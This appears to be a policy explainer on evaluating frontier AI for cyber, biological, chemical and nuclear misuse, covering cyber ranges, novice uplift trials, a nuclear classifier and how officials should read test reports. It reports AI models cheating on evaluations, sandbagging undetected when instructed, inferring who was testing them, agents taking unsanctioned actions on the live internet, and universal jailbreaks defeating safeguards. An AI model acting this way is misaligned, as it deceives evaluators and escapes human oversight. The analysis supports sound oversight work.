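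AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. It has stronger access controls and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. The model had to gain administrative control of the research network, and AISI gave it no guidance on how to do so.

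On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded on its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

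| Report | Range | Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
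| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved them.

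The test was easier than AISI intended, though, because a mistake in the range's configuration let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The configuration mistake is more serious because the main claim is that the models got through a hardened network, and the mistake removed part of the hardening. Until AISI corrects it and reruns the test, the result is strong evidence that the newest models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which faced the same range, but weaker evidence of how they would do against a properly configured range.

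Zero Energy still had no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and shut it out. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a good team plenty of time to do so. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Unlike real networks, Zero Energy had no old, unpatched machines and no employees to make mistakes.

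Irregular, a private testing company, reached a more cautious view of GPT-6 Astra than AISI did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This need not contradict AISI, since the two may mean different things by "hardened". The model scored 52 per cent for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular's results suggest that models have recently improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, the skill AISI's ranges test least.

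### Whether real attacks match the tests

Sceptics doubt that these tests are a good guide to real attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its public launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions, but a few months without a catastrophe are limited reassurance. The public had GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, while AISI and CAISI measure what models can do with safeguards off. Attackers also need time to build a new tool into their operations.

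By December 2026 there were more reports of real attacks. The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after an AI-powered hack. These attacks are consistent with the test results but don't confirm them, because "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a well-written phishing email to a break-in that a model carried out alone. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is closer to what the tests measure, since Claude did most of the work. That disclosure came five months before AISI first reported that a model had finished The Last Ones, so failure on a range did not mean that a model was of little use to a skilled attacker, who could step in whenever it got stuck.

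Testers obtained the most direct evidence that models can act against real targets by accident, when agents left their test environments, including during a routine evaluation at the AI Security Institute (AISI). A safer method is to let a model attack a live system with the owner's permission. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI has begun to do this on a small scale by having models look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud platform. A company that already pays people to break into its network once a year could let a model try first, with its security team on duty and recording when they notice the attack.

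## Testing models for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

In a hacking test, the model attacks a practice computer and proves it got in by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Nobody can run an equivalent test for a biological weapon, because making one is a crime and a laboratory accident could kill people who never agreed to take part. A model also can't do laboratory work by hand, so testers have to measure how far a person gets with its help, and testing people is slower and more expensive than testing software.

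Testers therefore rely on substitutes for real weapons work. They set models exam questions, watch volunteers do harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills, or run controlled trials in which only some volunteers may use a model. An exam is quick to mark, but it can't show whether a person could put the answers into practice. Laboratory studies give volunteers their supplies, so they don't test whether someone could obtain dangerous material. Outsiders also see less of this work than of the hacking tests. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers have to trust that the tasks are relevant to weapons.

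### Exams in biology and chemistry

Much of the evidence in AISI's December 2025 report comes from two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. AISI gave them to models and to people with PhDs or similar experience. Some questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment, and a separate set includes photographs like those a novice might send when asking for help.

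| Test | Experts' score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting in writing | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Second quarter of 2025, on two of the three |

By late 2025 the best models scored roughly 61 per cent on the biology questions, about 60 per cent higher than the experts. On troubleshooting, they scored almost 90 per cent higher. These comparisons somewhat overstate the models' advantage, because a person with a PhD knows one area of biology well and the exam covers many. But this can't explain the whole gap, because on a separate virology test OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

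To test something closer to practical work, AISI asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other AI models scored each protocol out of ten, with a score below five meaning the protocol lacked something essential. AISI checked the scoring by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

It also compared non-experts who wrote protocols for recovering a virus with a model's help with non-experts who had only the internet. The group with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that success was 4.7 times as likely. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply that about 34 per cent of the model group did; if half had, about 82 per cent.

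The AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies provide weaker evidence. The institute reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gave no figures, and the most motivated volunteers may have both used the model more and worked harder. The institute also says that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives.

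In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, the American testing body. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which security subject to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad ends, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale has kept the questions private.

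Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead, was most surprised that models usually answered even the questions they had identified as dual-use. She had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

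A model can be right to answer a dual-use question, since most people who ask how to make a protein have good reasons. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how a chemist, or a novice with a search engine, would do on the same questions. Sehwag presents the benchmark as a way to study how much models help novices, but it cannot measure that directly because only models take the test.

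### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The non-profit Active Site measured uplift directly in an in-person randomised trial, which its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes as the largest and longest such trial in the field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

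For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave the volunteers a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included items they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

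Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The model group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent, although chance could plausibly account for the gap. It also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could moderately reduce the chance of success, have no effect or more than double it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome they had registered in advance.

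The trial was too small for such difficult work. The team had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large uplift from those models but poor evidence against a moderate one.

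### Why high scores and a null trial can both be true

An expert who writes an exam question has already chosen the relevant details and put them in the right technical terms, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. The difference shows in scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices may have had older models, which would explain some of the gap, but they probably also failed to get the best answers from them.

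The novices' scores come from a Scale AI study that took place entirely on computers and involved no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate across the study's eight sets of tasks as those with only the internet.

The models also gave worse advice in the laboratory trial than their exam results would suggest. Volunteers with access to the models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the wrong ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Simplified test questions may not reveal this weakness. *LABBench2* (2026) made an earlier set of biology questions more realistic, for example by requiring models to write their own answers or find information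 in files, and accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent, depending on the model.

### Why the trial does not settle the matter for 2026 models

The volunteers mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which developers have since replaced several times. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts with colleagues from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and from RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would therefore remove one obstacle the first volunteers faced, though the others might remain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because users will become more skilled. In their trial, 40 per cent of the group given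 access to models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology and software. Also in that study, an older OpenAI model wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. GPT-5 has run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. An attacker would still need access to such a laboratory.

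However, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Those researchers already have laboratory experience, so the finding may not apply to novices.

More exam-style tests won't settle whether models can help people make these weapons. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Developers have begun to write tests that look more like ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that images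 chosen for scientific papers may be too clear to represent everyday lab data.

Some developers run their own small trials. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could be used as a weapon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the study did not cover laboratory skill or materials. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, while the other nine averaged about one point each. The comparison therefore depended heavily on which group that person was in.

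Reflection compared Beam with another model to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, which is a sensible question for a developer. A government also needs a comparison with the internet alone, because the total uplift from a series of models could be large even if each is only slightly more helpful than the last.

### Information, skill and materials

Experts disagree about what stops would-be attackers, and some think it is largely a lack of information. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has tested chatbots for safety, said one of them answered questions about a hypothetical attack that he "hadn't thought to ask", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. But finding and combining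 public information takes some expertise. Jasper Götting of SecureBio made this point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting a single synthesised answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

Others stress skill and materials. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a live agent "is not as simple as" putting genetic material into cells and waiting. Someone also has to work out why delicate experiments fail, a skill that textbooks teach badly. Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker must succeed at many steps in a row. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed.

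But if a model helped a little with every step, raising the chance of success at each of the seven from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing them all would rise about tenfold, from 0.8 to 8 per cent. Olvera's argument therefore depends on her view that models help substantially with sourcing and do little for the physical steps. It also assumes that the attacker can't repeat a failed step, though the volunteers in the novice trial could.

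That trial offers some support for the information view. Growing cells relies heavily on technique, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, far more than the team had expected. Fewer people than expected managed to assemble DNA. That task required choosing the right pieces and reagents, and the models' suggestions were often wrong. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show technique that is hard to describe in text. The trial did not test access to materials, because the organisers supplied them.

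A trial would need four groups to show whether a lack of information or a lack of skill holds people back. Half the volunteers would first receive several weeks of hands-on training in general laboratory technique, but no instructions for the trial's tasks. Within each half, some would have a 2026 model with safety filters off and others only the internet. All would try to make the same harmless virus. If the main obstacle is information, the model should help even untrained volunteers. If it is skill, training should help, and the model should add little without it. The model might also help only the trained volunteers, in which case governments should worry less about novices and more about people with some biology education. The organisers could also test how much of a barrier getting materials is by having some volunteers find and order their own harmless supplies.

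Such a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, if the untrained internet group finished as rarely as it did in 2025. Four groups would require over 1,200 volunteers, about eight times as many as Active Site recruited. More time or easier tasks would raise the completion rate and reduce that number. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million in government funding according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, might be able to afford the trial.

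The results would also arrive late, but a government could shorten the delay by reusing the laboratory and design to repeat the trial with each generation of models. It could then also compare results from year to year.

### Classified nuclear tests

Testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons is difficult because the examiner has to know the correct answers to questions about, for example, a warhead, and in the United States those answers are usually classified. A company cannot lawfully compile them, and a government expert cannot tell the company's staff which of the model's answers were right, because that would confirm classified information. Only a government can write the questions, mark the answers and keep both in a secure place.

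The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test the classifier without exposing government secrets or customers' conversations, Anthropic generated more than 300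 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts, perhaps 80, were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.5 per cent. Even a much lower rate matters when real attempts are rare. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were a real attempt and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for each attempt it caught.

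The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real conversations, including about discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a developer can still find it hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

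When it announced the classifier, Anthropic published the classifier's accuracy but not Claude's results in the NNSA's tests, so the public can judge the classifier a little better than the risk it addresses. Anthropic offered to share the method with other developers and thinks that governments and companies could work together in the same way on other threats. This would be harder in biology, because researchers publish much of the relevant knowledge and use it every day. An agency would struggle to write a list of warning signs that did not also describe ordinary research.

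## Judging what a test result shows

Officials deciding whether to object to a model's release rarely watch the tests. They get a report with scores, a comparison with older models and a short conclusion. A conclusion such as "no serious uplift found in two weeks of testing" could mean that the model can't help an attacker, or that the testers ran out of time, money or access before they discovered that it can. An official without technical training can find out which is more likely by asking a few questions.

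### Whether the testers got the model's best performance

Testers cap the number of tokens a model can use, which keeps costs down and makes models easier to compare. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in 2026 that the cap made little difference until recently, because models got stuck early and gained nothing from more tokens. Newer models make much better use of extra tokens. For AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), testers raised the cap on short hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the most capable models could then complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, up from about two.

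A low token cap most affects the longest tasks, which matter most to a government worried about serious attacks. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, on fewer than 30 million tokens. A low cap also makes progress look slower than it is. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget, so an ability that appeared to double every four months under the low cap would actually be doubling every two and a half.

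The official should ask for scores at several token budgets. If the score had stopped rising, more tokens would probably not have helped. If it was still rising when the test ended, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A small budget is sometimes enough. On a set of healthcare questions, where a model can't easily check its own work, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

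A faulty test can also produce a low score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts that found refusals and problems with the agents' tools. A pass rate counts a refusal as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task. AISI also acknowledges that it often can't retrain the models it tests and doesn't always build a scaffold to suit each one, so it may underestimate what they can do.

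### Whether the model found the answers elsewhere

A score can be too high if the model saw the questions in training or looked up the answers during the test. Keeping the questions private helps with the first problem. CAISI searched its old transcripts for the second and found models that had used the internet to find answers to hacking challenges. On Cybench, this produced a correct answer in at least 0.3 per cent of runs.

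Models also exploited mistakes in the scoring. On a set of tasks about known software flaws, at least 4.8 per cent of runs passed because the model had crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw. If a model had a reported success rate of 30 per cent and cheated that often, its real rate would be about 25 per cent.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. It counts any action outside the rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to keep successful attempts out of its published scores. Asking the model is a poor substitute for reading transcripts, because models described their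 own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating on a capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, so it can't explain a reassuringly low score. But it could lead a government to restrict a model for an ability the model doesn't have.

### Whether the model could tell it was being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can't easily disguise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

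In its December 2025 report, AISI said it had found no model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, without being told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that a model intended to underperform and found none, though a few models noticed the test and acted differently. Finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate below about one in 900 if the transcripts were a fair sample and the search could catch every case, but it could only catch cases where a model wrote down its intention.

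That is a serious limitation with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection when told to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Testers therefore might not notice if Astra sandbagged, although these findings don't show that it does so on its own initiative, and OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at staying within its instructions.

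AISI has also looked for signs of sandbagging in models' internal activity. This worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complicated task. It also requires more access than testers usually get to a closed model. An official who reads that there was "no sign of sandbagging" should therefore ask how the testers looked for it.

### Which version they tested, and for how long

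A report should identify the exact version tested, because one product name can cover more than one version. AISI, for example, tested two versions of Mythos Preview. One model can also have two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but only selected American organisations can use the Mythos version because of its potential for misuse in cyber and biology research, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A capability test of one would reveal a lot about the other, but a test of Fable's safeguards would not show how well Mythos is protected.

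Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. AISI could still find problems afterwards, but it could not report them in time for Anthropic to fix the safeguards before launch.

The number of days testers had is only a rough guide to how much testing they did. On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took nearly 43 hours, so two weeks would allow only seven such runs one after another. Testers can run many copies at once if the developer provides enough computing power, but people still have to read the transcripts. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to verify their results. The official should therefore ask how many runs the testers completed and how many transcripts they read.

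### Who could check the work

The best check is for a second team to repeat the tests with the same access. This is easiest with open models. AISI and CAISI agreed on GLM-5.2's skill at short hacking tasks, which is more convincing than either result alone, though the two bodies work closely together and could overlook the same problems.

A second team can test a closed model only if the developer gives that team access too. The public often can't read the first team's results, but officials can ask for the classified details and have experts from another agency read a sample of transcripts. Reading the transcripts would at least show whether the model cheated or the tools broke.

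Government testing is still needed when private evaluators test models. In the Associated Press report on CAISI, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One useful role would be to repeat some of the private tests without telling the company in advance which ones.

### A dangerous ability or a failed safeguard

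These questions mostly concern what a model can do. A developer may instead accept that its model has a dangerous ability and argue that safeguards will stop customers from using it. When a developer says a model is safe, the official needs to know whether it lacks the ability or has safeguards that block its use. The difference matters most if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters but can't easily add an ability it never had.

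GPT-6 Astra was both more dangerous and better protected than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI put it at the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. But *Path to Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

An attacker can keep trying, however, so a 91.5 per cent refusal rate doesn't mean a 91.5 per cent chance of stopping a determined person. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of ten attempts would get past them about 59 per cent of the time. This is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring.

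AISI's December 2025 report is the fullest public account of how well safeguards resist attack. For every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets a model to answer a range of requests it should refuse. The answers obtained this way were almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

The effort required to defeat safeguards had risen sharply for some models. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That figure compares only two models in one of the best-defended subjects. The attack on the first model also used a weakness that was already public, while the second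 required a new attack. AISI found much less progress outside biology, and simple, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models.

Across the models AISI compared, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI thinks the developer's effort matters most. This is encouraging because developers can choose to put more effort into safeguards, but it also means that officials can't assume the next, more capable model will be better protected.

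CAISI has published less on this, mostly about the weak refusals of Chinese models. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI was helping it improve the security of its agents, and that AISI had been testing the company's biological safeguards since May on an ongoing basis rather than for a single launch.

Continuing work makes sense because a safeguard result can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI announced that it had automated the creation of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so even if one attack took seven hours of expert work, the next may take less. Until the developer fixes the weakness, other people may be able to copy a published attack in minutes.

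Even a safeguard that eventually fails can give defenders time to fix their systems before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. But developers and governments still disagree about how serious a particular failure is. After a dispute over its Fable 5 model, Anthropic used *Redeploying Fable 5* to call for a shared standard for judging severity, and began developing one with other companies.

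### Testing has become risky

In July 2026, AI agents in AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

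The conditions that make a test more informative can also make it more dangerous. AISI is tightening its control of internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also plans an independent review with METR. Officials who commission such tests should decide beforehand who can stop a test and who must warn outsiders if something goes wrong.

Safety restrictions on a test may also lower a model's score. An agent that can't download a tool it needs may fail a task that an attacker's agent would complete. A report should list these restrictions so that officials don't mistake their effects for limits on the model's ability.

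### What a minister may conclude from two weeks of testing

Suppose the report that found "no serious uplift" in two weeks is about biological weapons. The minister can conclude that these testers, with this version of the model and this budget, found no help that they considered serious. The result doesn't show that the model can't provide such help, that its safeguards would hold, or that the next version will be as safe.

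The minister should first ask what the testers measured. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, so a two-week test could not have repeated it. The testers probably used exam questions or a short computer exercise. If the model did badly on these with safeguards off and a generous budget, the result is reassuring. If it did well and the testers still judged that novices would fail in a laboratory, their conclusion depends on assumptions about laboratory work that they did not test. The minister should also ask whether "uplift" means more help than the internet provides or only more than the previous model provided.

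If the testers had the model only with its safeguards on, the minister should ask for another test with them off.

A rough calculation can show how much a clean result should change the minister's mind. Suppose advisers thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance the model provided serious uplift, and that a good two-week test would detect such uplift 60 per cent of the time. If the test never raises false alarms, the chance after a clean result is:

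(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9 per cent

If a poor test would detect serious uplift only 20 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance of serious uplift only to about 17 per cent. The advisers' figures would be guesses, but the advisers would have to say how likely the test was to miss serious uplift.

A remaining risk of 9 per cent might be acceptable for a closed model that the developer can monitor and withdraw, provided testers retest it after each major upgrade. The same result would be a much weaker reason to accept the release of an open model, because nobody can recall it.

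## Acting on a finding by restricting or delaying a model

A government that thinks a model is too dangerous can ask the developer to fix it, limit who may use it, delay its release or force it off the market. In June 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had a national law written for any of these actions. That month the US government used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. It also persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6.

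### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they shared one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

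Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding.

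On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

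### The disputed evidence

Lutnick's letter did not describe the security problem. Anthropic said that evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

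In its fuller account on 30 June, the company added that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws it found. By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They show less about the bypass itself, because even a weak model can find an easy flaw. The government had reason to worry if the bypass could also make Fable find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such ability, but its post doesn't describe trying it on harder targets.

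The government's evidence is even harder to judge. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but Rasser notes that the technical details, and whether any third party confirmed them, remain unclear.

The disagreement was partly about what a safeguard is supposed to stop. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may therefore get past the filters but obtain only harmless help. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts Amazon's finding in that category. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the developer's own judgment of which help is harmless.

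### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the order. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The filter also interrupts ordinary programming work more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own account, but if Anthropic's is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

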